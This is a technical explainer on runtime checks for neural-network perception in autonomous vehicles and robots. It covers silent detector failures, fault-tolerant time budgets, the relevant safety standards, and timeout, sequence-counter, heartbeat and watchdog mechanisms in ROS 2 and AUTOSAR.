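# Checking the inputs, outputs and timing of learned perception and control in autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots

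## How a learned model reaches the brakes, and what can go wrong on the way

Many cars, aircraft and mobile robots find the objects around them with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Other software uses the network's output to steer and brake. Because the network is sometimes wrong, and its sensors and computers can fail, engineers add runtime checks, which are tests that run while the machine is moving. A component called a monitor carries out these checks by observing the learned model, and it can reject the model's data or trigger a response. The response is often a switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour or controller that takes over when a check fails.

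### From camera frame to brake pedal

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a camera detector that produces 20 results a second covers 0.75 m between results. This rate is realistic. According to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from comma.ai, runs its vision pipeline at 20 Hz (cycles per second) and its control loop at 100 Hz.

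Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. The camera delivers a frame, a grid of pixel values with a timestamp. The detector network turns the frame into a short list of objects, each with a box around it, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker matches this list against earlier ones, gives each object a lasting identity and estimates its velocity, here perhaps 1.4 m/s towards the car's lane. A prediction step extends that motion into possible future paths, with a probability for each.

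The planner combines those paths with a map and the car's position and speed, and computes a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. Here the trajectory ends in a stop. The controller compares the trajectory with the car's actual motion and computes a target steering angle and a target acceleration, say −4 m/s², which would halt the car in about 28 m. An adapter looks up the brake-pedal position that gives this deceleration on this vehicle, and an actuator applies the brakes.

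This section follows the division of labour in Autoware, an open-source driving system with unusually full documentation. Its *Perception component design* covers detection, tracking and prediction, *Planning* covers the trajectory, and *Control component design* covers the commands. The rates below come from Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*. The developers observed them in 2023 while running a tutorial and do not present them as requirements.

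| Hand-over | What passes | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector to tracker | Objects with shape, class and confidence | 10 Hz |
| Prediction to planner | Objects with likely future paths | 10 Hz |
| Localisation to planner | The car's own position and motion | 50 Hz |
| Planner to controller | Trajectory | 10 Hz |
| Controller to vehicle interface | Target steering angle, speed and acceleration | 33 Hz |

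The steps run at different speeds, so the faster ones reuse old data. With a 100 Hz controller, the example car computes five commands in a row from one camera result. Without a timing check, the controller could keep issuing new commands on schedule for some time after the detector had stopped. Some delay is unavoidable, and Autoware's *Architecture design* prioritizes predictable computing time over short computing time.

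### An impossible speed, a frozen computer and a missing pedestrian

Invalid data break a rule that someone could have written in advance. If the example car's speed reading jumps from 15 m/s to 90 m/s in 0.05 s, the implied acceleration is 1,500 m/s², roughly 150 times gravity, and a single comparison detects the fault. Image faults can be harder to detect. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists shifted pixels and random noise among the hardware faults that reach perception models. A size check detects a frame with half its bytes missing, but a frame whose rows have all shifted sideways is the correct size, so finding that fault requires checking the image itself.

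Correct data can also arrive late or not at all. In January 2021 an openpilot user reported that the driving computer, a comma two, froze in a slight curve and then rebooted; Lightrun's *comma two freeze and reboot while engaged* reproduces the report. The driver first noticed that the car did not tighten its path with the bend, and then saw lane-keeping warnings on the dashboard. The freeze felt like 15 to 30 seconds. This is one person's recollection, from a community version of the software, and the duration may well be wrong, but even in 15 seconds a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 225 m.

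In the remaining kind of failure, the software keeps running and the data keep arriving, but their content is wrong. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) drove a simulated car with a camera-based pedestrian detector round a corner into a low sun. Glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and for 12 consecutive frames the network missed a pedestrian who had been in clear view before the turn. The example car produces 20 results a second, so it would travel 9 m in the 0.6 s that 12 results take. In two other runs, the network detected something where the pedestrian stood but labelled it with high confidence as another object, such as a statue.

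An error of this sort is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that arrives on time, in the right format and without any error signal. Yang and Wang built 100 deliberately difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, and the detector violated their safety requirement in 31 of them without any internal indication. To meet the requirement, the detector had to keep its confidence steady as well as detect the pedestrian, so at least one of the 31 violations was a brief dip in the confidence score while the pedestrian stayed in the output.

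Tests of production cars have had similar results, usually without identifying the cause. In trials by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, road.cc reported, a Honda CR-V did not slow at all for a pedestrian dummy in reflective clothing, and a Mazda CX-5 failed to stop for one wearing reflective strips. The cause is unclear, according to Collision Repair Mag, and could lie in the sensor, the network or the braking logic. In tests by AAA, the American motoring federation, automatic braking avoided no night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2019 and 60 percent of them in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing still had mixed effects at night, sometimes improving avoidance and sometimes preventing detection completely.

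### Why ordinary diagnostics overlook the missing pedestrian

Conventional software diagnostics compare a measurement with a rule. An older version of openpilot's messaging library, which comma.ai publishes as *Source code for cereal.messaging*, has three simple examples. The receiver counts a sender as alive if its latest message arrived within ten expected periods, which is 0.5 s for a 20 Hz source. It checks whether messages arrive within about 20 percent of the expected rate. It also reads a flag that the sender sets to mark its data as valid.

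A stalled detector fails the first of these tests within half a second. If the whole computer freezes, as the 2021 driver described, any test running on it freezes too, so only something outside it can raise the alarm. A detector that misses the pedestrian in the glare passes all three tests. Its messages arrive every 0.05 s, and the flag reads "valid" because the network ran without an exception. The object list contains no pedestrian, but the same list would be correct on an empty road, so no test of the message alone can detect the error.

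To tell them apart, the car would need to know which objects are actually on the road, but it relies on the perception network to find that out. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, identify this lack of ground truth as the main difference from ordinary runtime verification, where a monitor can often measure the system's state and check directly whether a required property holds.

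The way a detector produces its list makes matters worse. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, took apart two older designs. One of them, RetinaNet, covers a 640 by 480 pixel image with 163,206 candidate boxes. The network adjusts the boxes and scores each one for every class it knows and for "background". The detector then drops every candidate below a minimum score, and where several boxes overlap on one object it keeps the highest-scoring one. A pedestrian can disappear at any point along the way:

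- no candidate box covers the person closely enough;
- the adjustment moves a well-placed box away;
- the classifier picks another class;
- the classifier scores every box on the person as background;
- a badly placed box with a higher score displaces a good one.

If the classifier scores the person as background, no entry for that person reaches the planner, so it has no low confidence score to make it cautious. The phrase "missed with high confidence" is therefore slightly loose. It fits the pedestrian labelled as a statue, but not the one lost in the glare, who was never detected.

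Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a detector's low confidence warns of its errors. They used a detector that works on lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and marked each frame in which it missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. A box more than 3 m off counted as a miss. Of 6,019 test frames, 918, or about 15 percent, contained an error. The researchers then raised an alarm when the highest confidence score in a frame was low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the alarm perfectly separates good frames from bad, it scored 0.436, worse than chance. They suggest this is likely because frames with misses tend to be crowded, and in a crowded frame at least one object nearly always gets a high score.

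Misses are common in camera detectors too. In tests reported in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), the detector YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people in a standard set of everyday photographs. The figure does not apply directly to a car, because the photographs are not road scenes and a lower score threshold would have found more people, along with more false detections. But it does show that a respected detector can miss a large share of the people in view while working as designed.

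A human driver does not reliably compensate for this either. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

### From range checks to models without a specification

The tests that catch impossible speeds and stalled processes come from safety-critical computing and are much older than neural networks in cars. A range check rejects a reading outside limits an engineer set in advance. A watchdog is an independent timer that triggers a response unless the supervised program resets it in time. Avionics engineers use such monitors as part of a wider scheme called fault detection, isolation and recovery (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019, *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*). Roboticists have built similar monitors under names like "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer".

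Ferreira and colleagues, who collected those names, observe that traditional monitors check a system's decisions and often assume its perception is correct. This can be enough for a factory robot. To keep the robot from hitting a person, a monitor can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest object its laser detects, without distinguishing a person from a pallet. The task is harder for an emergency brake in traffic. If the brake should stop the car for pedestrians but only slow it for a moving vehicle, it must distinguish between the two, which it can't do from distance alone. Stopping for everything would be safe in one sense but would make the car nearly useless.

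So the car needs a classifier, but nobody has managed to write down in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Developers train the network on labelled examples, which take the place of a specification. Monitor designers therefore no longer have a rule to check the output against, so many monitors check whether the input resembles the training data. An input that does not is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

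Out-of-distribution (OOD) is easily confused with the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to work. Heavy snow may be outside the ODD of a shuttle designed for dry streets. A pedestrian in a winter coat can be within a car's ODD but still be OOD for a detector trained on summer footage. The distinction is less clear in practice because developers often leave part of the ODD unwritten and rely on the collected data to define it.

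An input's resemblance to the training data is an imperfect guide to whether the network's output is correct. Networks can assign high probabilities to their answers even on inputs unrelated to their training. In the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a network trained to read handwritten digits received 10,000 pictures of clothing and gave some digit a probability of at least 0.95 for around 4,000 of them. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and that models also fail on familiar ones. They prefer to judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it detects.

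### Where the checks sit

In the example car, an input check tests each camera frame before the network uses it, and an output check examines the object list before the planner acts on it. A monitor can also read the network's internal values while it runs. Timing checks belong at every hand-over because any step can stall. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) reviewed monitors of inputs, internal values and outputs and concluded that no single one covers all the risks. Input tests find obvious anomalies but detect subtler ones less reliably, monitors of internal values often need a lot of computing power, and output tests are less reliable because the network can give wrong answers high confidence scores.

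An output check on a silent failure must rely on indirect evidence, such as a second sensor, the laws of motion or consistency over time. Yang and Wang's monitor, which checked consistency, raised an alarm in the glare because a pedestrian it had been tracking at close range disappeared without leaving the area. It missed the pedestrians relabelled as other objects because it had no rule about labels.

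Further down the chain, Autoware's validator examines the trajectory before the controller receives it, and a command gate limits abnormal values such as a sudden change of steering. These output checks help against a faulty planner or controller, but they may do little when the detector misses a pedestrian, because a smooth trajectory at a sensible speed can still pass through the place where the person is standing. Autoware also gives its planner the lidar points that belong to any obstacle, with no class attached, so a person missing from the object list may still appear there. A car that relies on one camera and one detector lacks this second source of information.

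The number of places to put a check also depends on how much of the chain is learned. Autoware 2.0 offers a learned planner beside its rule-based one, and the validator still checks the resulting trajectory. The new architecture also provides for a selector that would check several candidate trajectories and pick one, but version 2.0.0 does not yet run it. Some research systems train one network to turn images directly into steering and acceleration. Such a network need not produce an object list or a trajectory, so a monitor may have only the frame, the network's internal values and the final command to check.

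## Deciding what counts as valid and how quickly a fault must be caught

Before engineers can write a check, they have to decide what it should reject. They can start from a hazard, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its lane", and trace it back from the brakes towards the camera. At each hand-over they work out what the receiving program needs, and how soon, to prevent the hazard. They write the answer down as a contract for that interface, with these terms:

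- the unit, the permitted range and the fastest credible change of each value;
- the update rate and the maximum data age, which is the longest allowed time between a sensor's measurement and the moment the car uses a result based on it;
- the required response to a breach, the deadline for that response, and who has the authority to carry it out.

A range check can miss a unit error. The example car travels at 15 m/s, which is 54 km/h. If its speed sensor reports km/h to a planner that works in m/s, the planner treats the value as 54 m/s, and a range check with a limit of 60 m/s accepts it.

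### Pairing each failure with a response

Autoware.Auto, a forerunner of today's Autoware, has a short public example of such an analysis. It covers the vehicle interface, the last program before the car's own electronics. The developers went through the program's steps in order, listed the ways each could fail, and gave each failure a response or a reason for not needing one. The main pairs are these:

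| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Commands do not arrive in time | Come to a safe stop |
| A command is older than the latest one received | Ignore it and warn |
| A value is out of range | Clamp it to a configured limit; warn if it is far outside |
| A value fluctuates too rapidly | Smooth it with a low-pass filter |
| A person is driving manually | Send the vehicle no commands |
| The vehicle does not acknowledge a command | Warn after a set time |
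| The vehicle's own data stop arriving | Alert the developer and run the timeout behaviour, which may not remove the whole risk |

Late and old data get different responses. The car must stop when commands stop arriving, because the interface has nothing valid left to follow. If an old command arrives after a newer one, the interface can keep following the newer one.

Clamping suits commands better than measurements. If a controller requests a deceleration of 12 m/s² and the interface clamps it to 8, the car still brakes hard. But if a speed sensor reports 90 m/s and the receiver clamps that to 60, the controller gets a false speed that looks valid, so the receiver should reject the measurement instead.

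In the manual-driving row, the software does not compete with the driver for control. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act physically, warns that human intervention gives little protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. The survey also notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, so the contract for such a robot needs a different response from the one in the first row of the table.

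Carmakers want much of this behaviour built into the software platform. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (2026) lists requirements gathered from industry for the middleware that carries messages between a car's programs. The platform should report missing, corrupted or out-of-sequence data and substitute a default or "invalid" value. It should also let engineers set how long an error must last, or how many times it must occur, before it counts as confirmed. ROS 2, the robotics middleware that Autoware uses, has no central fault manager, so developers have to build one or spread its job across their own programs.

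The substitute for a missing object list has to be a value that the planner can distinguish from a measurement. An empty list, the natural default, is unsuitable because the planner would treat it as a clear road.

Autoware.Auto's analysis contains no ranges or time limits. A team that adopts it has to work them out from its own vehicle and hazards, and the time limits take the most work.

### The time budget for one pedestrian

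Suppose the example car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and becomes visible 30 m ahead. In the worst case, the detector fails at that moment.

The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 225 / 12 = 18.75 m to stop. If it has 30 m in which to stop, 11.25 m remains, which it covers in 0.75 s, so full braking must begin within that time. If the brakes need 0.25 s to build up pressure, and perception and planning need 0.20 s, then 0.30 s remains for noticing the fault, or six frames at 20 frames a second.

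*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses a similar calculation to count how many distance estimates a perception system produces before it is too late to brake. The calculation multiplies the spare distance by the frame rate, divides by the speed and rounds down. For the example car, this gives 11.25 × 20 / 15 = 15 estimates. The delays in computing and braking use up nine of them.

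In general, the time left for noticing a fault is

d/v − v/(2a) − 0.45 s,

where d is the distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible, v the speed and a the deceleration. Speed counts twice: a faster car reaches the pedestrian sooner and also needs longer to stop.

| Speed | Visible at 20 m | Visible at 30 m | Visible at 40 m | Visible at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.72 s | 1.72 s | 2.72 s | 3.72 s |
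| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | none | 0.30 s | 0.97 s | 1.63 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | none | none | none | 0.38 s |

"None" means the car would hit the pedestrian even with every component working, so no monitor can help and the car has to drive more slowly. The margin at 15 m/s is thin and disappears if the pedestrian becomes visible at 25.5 m instead of 30 m, or if the car goes about 5 km/h faster. It also disappears on a slippery road, where braking at 4 m/s² takes 28 m and leaves only about 2 m, which the car covers in about an eighth of a second.

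A monitor that misses the deadline can still reduce the harm. With the 0.5 s limit from the older openpilot library, the example car would start braking 0.2 s too late and reach the pedestrian at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h). A timeout therefore has to be based on the hazard as well as the sender's usual message interval, although this example does not make the 0.5 s limit wrong for openpilot, which relies on an attentive driver. Any frames a monitor uses to confirm an alarm count toward the same six-frame limit.

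With the budget worked out, an engineer can fill in the contract for the object list that the detector sends to the planner. The values here are illustrative:

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Metres and metres per second, relative to the car | Convention |
| Range | Position up to 150 m ahead; confidence from 0 to 1 | Reach of the sensor; definition of the score |
| Rate of change | A pedestrian's speed changes by at most 10 m/s² | Limits of human movement |
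| Update rate | 20 Hz | Detector design |
| Maximum data age | 0.20 s when the plan is ready | Time budget |
| Response | Brake at 6 m/s² | A gentler stop needs more room |
| Deadline | Notice within 0.30 s; full braking within 0.75 s | Time budget |
| Authority | The monitor can brake without the planner's agreement | The planner relies on the faulty list |

How a car responds to a fault and how quickly the fault must be caught depend on each other. A team that wants the car to stop gently, perhaps to protect the traffic behind, has to make it detect the fault sooner, lower its speed or accept that it will not always stop in time.

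### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites this definition and adds that vehicle safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within the interval.

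Detection therefore gets only part of the interval, because the system must then react and reach a safe state. The chipmaker Texas Instruments uses the term "diagnostic test interval" for the longest time a safety mechanism takes to detect a fault. Some of the company's tests run continuously, while others, such as a check of memory contents, run periodically. If a fault begins just after a periodic test has run, the test cannot catch it until the next run, so that wait counts as detection time. If the example car checked its stored network weights once a second, it could not rely on that check to catch a corrupted weight within 0.30 s.

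The definition does not specify when the hazardous event begins. In the example, one engineer might choose the last moment at which full braking still prevents a collision, which gives an interval of 0.75 s. Another might choose the impact itself, which gives 2.0 s, the time an unbraked car takes to cover the 30 m. After subtracting the same 0.45 s of delays, the second engineer would allow 1.55 s for noticing the fault, and the brakes would take full effect just as the car reached the pedestrian. The second choice works only if the engineer also subtracts the time that braking needs.

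*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* criticizes current practice because engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard starts. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires developers to identify the fault tolerant time interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how.

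How this time is divided depends partly on negotiation, because different companies often build the parts. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) describes this difficulty for commercial trucks, whose electronics are developed by many separate organizations. In the example car, if the brake supplier's final design needs 0.35 s to build up pressure instead of 0.25 s, the monitor's share falls from six frames to four.

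Strictly, the interval starts with a fault, and a detector that misses a pedestrian may have no fault in this sense, but the car still has the same distance in which to stop. Cheng and colleagues apply this reasoning to perception errors. If a detector loses an object and the monitor detects the loss only after a delay, the car keeps moving in the meantime, and if the delay is long enough, even full braking will be too late.

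*The missing link* (2021) expresses this as a number of missed detections. In its example, a car with a detector running at 10 frames a second is braking for a stopped vehicle. If the braking is interrupted, the car has to brake harder afterwards, and an interruption of five frames is enough to make a collision unavoidable. But the tracker keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector has to miss the vehicle in at least 14 consecutive frames, or 1.4 s, before the lapse becomes hazardous. This extra tolerance exists only for objects already being tracked, so it doesn't apply to the pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind the van.

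### What the standards require

The standards for road vehicles divide failures by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a frozen computer or an impossible speed reading. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods in the first edition's part 6, on software. Six of them, including range checks and plausibility checks, are for detecting errors. The current edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken.

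The failure to detect the pedestrian in the glare therefore falls mainly under ISO 21448, published in 2022. The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from what it calls functional insufficiencies, such as a gap in a specification or a component that performs too poorly for its task. ISO's draft successor to the standard excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers.

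This division helps organise development work, but a monitor in a moving car often cannot apply it. A pedestrian can vanish from the object list because a memory error corrupted the network or because the network handles glare badly, and the list looks the same in both cases. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses both kinds of fault, covering "output insufficiencies" of AI elements as well as their systematic errors and random hardware errors. The ISO draft has clauses on setting thresholds, deriving safety requirements and choosing architectural measures. The specification deals mainly with machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

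The monitor must also be sufficiently independent of the learned component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains the reasoning under IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard on which ISO 26262 is based. If developers can show this independence and have removed the causes of failures that could affect both, they may treat the learned component as not safety-related. The monitor then has to meet the safety level originally assigned to the network. This is attractive because engineers know how to build a small rule-based program to a high standard. But safety then depends entirely on the monitor's rules, and even a carefully built monitor will miss faults that its rules don't cover.

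In aviation, guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, comes closer to a list of runtime checks. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets objectives for developers. The system should be able to monitor:

- whether its inputs stay inside the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and statistical distribution;
- whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits;
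- whether its confidence in those outputs stays at the specified level.

Developers should also record the results of this monitoring, and their requirements should cover the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. An ordinary range check can miss these inputs, because each value can be within its allowed range even when the combination did not appear in the model's training data.

All of these documents are changing. ISO confirmed part 6 of ISO 26262 in 2024 but has since marked it for revision, and a third edition exists as an ISO draft. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot for part 8 of the same standard on 14 October 2026. In January 2024 the safety company UL predicted in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* that the new edition would adapt part 6 to machine learning and would not appear before 2027. The ballot dates fit that timing. ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July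 2026. According to ISO's record, ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since February 2026, and two earlier follow-up projects ended without a result.

EASA released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present. A separate EASA proposal from November 2025 would turn AI trustworthiness into detailed specifications. EASA's summary still described it as a proposal in September 2026. A second proposal, to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.

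### Why an image resists a contract

An engineer can easily write a contract that requires a camera frame to have a set number of pixels, each between 0 and 255, and a recent timestamp, but this excludes very little. For a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits, and every such image passes the range check. Almost all would look like noise, and no simple rule on pixel values separates the images that show a pedestrian from those that don't.

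ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each stage of the design against them. Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the difficulty of doing this for perception by asking, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A training set does not replace a specification, because it contains a finite number of cases and a specification also covers cases that nobody has collected. Salay and Czarnecki also worked out which of the standard's methods would still apply without a specification. Weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would not.

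One way round this is to describe the conditions in which the camera works. EASA suggests parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur, which a program can measure. It also acknowledges that computer vision will need "a semantic approach" for some parameters, and wants experts to review those defined by meaning, such as weather or time of year. Even a short list of conditions becomes unmanageable, since ten conditions with five levels each give almost ten million combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that EASA's guidance nevertheless requires developers to show complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps. Even when a frame's brightness, contrast and blur are acceptable, the detector can miss a person in it.

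Another way is to write the contract for the detector's output over time instead of for the image. Yang and Wang turn "Detect pedestrians reliably", which no program can test, into a testable rule: whenever an object is a pedestrian less than 30 m away, the confidence score must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 s. At 20 frames a second, that gives the detector two frames. They write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured values change over time, and software turns each rule into a monitor. Before the car is on the road, they simulate sensor faults and bad weather to find gaps in the rules, and they adjust the limits after a false alarm or a missed hazard.

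The rule's weakness is its condition, "whenever an object is a pedestrian". On the road, the monitor usually relies on the detector to identify objects. If the detector labels a person as a statue, the condition is never met and the rule counts as satisfied. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the detector must not label an actual pedestrian as a statue. This rule works in a simulator, where the true identity of every object is available. Applying it in a car would require another source of that information, such as a second sensor or the car's own earlier observations.

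Earlier observations helped in the glare, but they cannot help if the person steps out from behind the van at 30 m and the detector misses that person from the first frame.

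## Detecting late, stale and missing data

The contract for the example car's object list limits data age to 0.20 s and gives the monitor 0.30 s to detect a fault. Enforcing these limits takes several checks, because the detector may stop, skip a frame, send the same result twice, or deliver results at regular intervals but each one half a second after the camera recorded the scene. Some checks run in the program that receives the data, and others supervise the program or computer that produces it.

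### Checks on incoming messages

An arrival timeout uses a timer that the planner restarts whenever an object list arrives. If the timer reaches its limit, say 100 ms, the planner treats the next list as missing. The timeout detects a crashed detector, a cut cable or a long stall, but it does not detect data that are steadily late. If a congested network slows down gradually until every message takes 300 ms, lists still arrive about every 50 ms and the timer never reaches its limit.

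ROS 2 provides this timeout as a setting named "deadline". According to ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings*, it is the longest expected time between messages, and developers can attach a function that runs when the sender or the receiver exceeds it. By default there is usually no limit, so a receiver can wait forever without an alarm. A receiver that requests a shorter limit than the sender offers does not connect to that sender and gets no data from it.

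*ROS QoS* (Burek, 2019), the design document for these settings, explains that the middleware measures the timing. A message that reaches the middleware in time meets the deadline even if the planner is too busy to read it. The alarm function runs only when the program next checks for events, so a program that hangs may never run its own alarm.

A data-age check can detect steady lateness. The camera driver records the time of exposure, every later program copies that timestamp into its own output, and the planner subtracts it from the current time. A list older than 0.20 s fails the check. The planner has to repeat the subtraction each time it uses a list, because the data keep aging after they arrive. The check also needs accurate clocks. If the camera's clock runs 100 ms ahead of the planner's, a list that is 250 ms old appears to be 150 ms old and passes.

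The original timestamp must also be kept through every processing step. ROS 2 has a "lifespan" setting that discards messages older than a limit, but Burek explains that it measures age from when the message is sent, unless the developer supplies another time. A detector that spends 150 ms on a frame therefore sends a result with an apparent age of zero. The middleware drops expired messages silently, so the receiver still needs a timeout to detect that nothing is arriving.

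A sequence counter reveals missing, repeated and out-of-order messages. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common specifications for vehicle software, includes one in its end-to-end protection. The sender adds three things to each message: a number that rises by one every time, an identifier for the kind of data, and a checksum computed from the contents. The receiver recomputes the checksum to detect corrupted bits and compares the number with the last one it received:

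- the same number again means a repeated message;
- an increase of one means that nothing is missing;
- a slightly larger increase means that some messages are missing, but the new one still counts as valid if the gap is within a set limit;
- an increase beyond that limit is an error.

AUTOSAR lists delay among the faults that a counter can detect. This works when a delay begins, because the receiver looks for a new message and finds none. If every message after that is 300 ms late, the counter still rises by one each time, so the check no longer detects the delay. The receiver also has to run the check on a fixed schedule, because a check that runs only when a message arrives can't detect that messages have stopped.

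### Checks on the program and the computer

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a program is still running. ROS 2 implements it through a "liveliness" setting with two levels. At the automatic level, according to Burek, the middleware sends the signal on the program's behalf. This reveals a crashed process but not a fault inside a running one, so a detector stuck in an endless loop can still count as alive. According to the current documentation, ROS 2 at this level also counts all of a program's outputs as alive when any one of them has sent a message, so a detector that still publishes its temperature could appear healthy after it has stopped publishing its object list. At the manual level, the program has to show that each output is alive, either by sending data on it or by making an explicit call.

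AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* describes a stricter version. Developers place checkpoints in a program's code, and the program reports each time it reaches one. "Alive supervision" counts these reports over a set period and compares the total with an expected number, so it catches a program that runs too often or too rarely. The example car has a limit of 0.30 s for noticing a fault, so a count over 0.2 s would fit, with four reports expected from a 20 Hz detector.

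The checkpoint's position limits what the supervisor can learn from the count. If the only checkpoint is at the start of the detector's loop, the supervisor can confirm that the loop keeps restarting, but not that it ever runs the network.

An execution deadline limits the time between two checkpoints, such as when the detector reads a frame and when it finishes the object list. It catches a run that takes 80 ms instead of 45 ms. AUTOSAR's version also sets a minimum time, so it can catch a run that returns after 2 ms because it skipped the network. An execution deadline does not count time the frame spends waiting before the first checkpoint or after the second. A third form of supervision checks that a program reaches its checkpoints in a permitted order.

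All these software checks stop if the computer freezes, as it did for the openpilot driver in 2021, but a hardware watchdog timer keeps running. In AUTOSAR's design, the supervising program regularly sets a counter to a starting value. A driver lowers the counter by one each time it resets the watchdog timer, and stops resetting the timer when the counter reaches zero. If the supervising program hangs, the counter reaches zero, the timer expires and the hardware restarts the computer. With a counter of five, a reset every 10 ms and a hardware limit of 20 ms, this takes about 70 ms.

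This arrangement can fail if a faulty supervising program keeps setting the counter without evaluating the checkpoints properly, so AUTOSAR suggests that the supervisor may need checkpoints of its own. While the computer restarts, it sends no commands, so a different unit has to be able to brake the car.

### How a chain can be late when every program is on time

Suppose the camera takes a frame every 50 ms and the detector needs 45 ms to process it. The tracker and the planner each start on their own 100 ms timer, read the newest data available, and need 20 ms and 60 ms to finish. All three meet their own deadlines with time to spare, but the age of the camera data behind the finished plan can vary by more than a factor of two:

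| Program | Deadline | Running time | Data age at finish, best case | Data age at finish, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 50 ms | 45 ms | 45 ms | 45 ms |
| Tracker | 100 ms | 20 ms | 65 ms | 115 ms |
| Planner | 100 ms | 60 ms | 125 ms | 275 ms |

The difference is waiting time. If the tracker starts just before a new detector result arrives, it reads the previous result, which has already waited nearly 50 ms. If the planner starts just before a new tracker result, its data have waited almost another 100 ms. The three deadlines add up to only 250 ms, less than the worst case. Because the timers repeat at fixed intervals, their alignment when the software starts can largely determine the delay. It could be near 125 ms on one trip and near 275 ms after the next restart.

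The controller follows each plan until the next one is ready 100 ms later, and by then the camera data behind the earlier plan are 375 ms old. A pedestrian who steps out just after the camera takes a frame first appears in the next frame, 50 ms later. With the longest waits, the first plan that accounts for the pedestrian is also ready 375 ms after they step out. Sobhani and Kim (2025), in *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a recent finding that these two delays, the maximum data age and the maximum reaction time, are equivalent, and use the maximum reaction time to represent both.

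The example car's time budget includes 200 ms for perception and planning. If they take 375 ms, the time left to notice a fault falls from 300 ms to 125 ms, or from six frames to two.

End-to-end latency is counted from the sensor's measurement, so it leaves out the wait between an event and the next frame. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) includes this wait and divides reaction time into the wait for a frame, the computing time and the time data sit idle. This sum can still underestimate the reaction time, because the perception software may need several frames to register a change on the road.

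### Queues between fast and slow programs

Engineers can remove the waiting by starting each program as soon as its input arrives. This works as long as no program is slower than the one before it. Suppose the tracker sends 20 results a second and the planner takes 100 ms to process each one. By default, ROS 2 keeps the last ten messages for a receiver, so the queue fills in about a second. After that, each new result pushes out the oldest, and each result the planner reads has already waited about 0.45 s. The car covers nearly 7 m in that time.

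Every check passes except the data-age check. Results arrive every 50 ms, the planner takes 100 ms to process each one it reads, and both programs send their heartbeats. The queue discards every second result, so the sequence numbers that the planner reads go up in twos, but a counter check accepts this if it tolerates one missing message.

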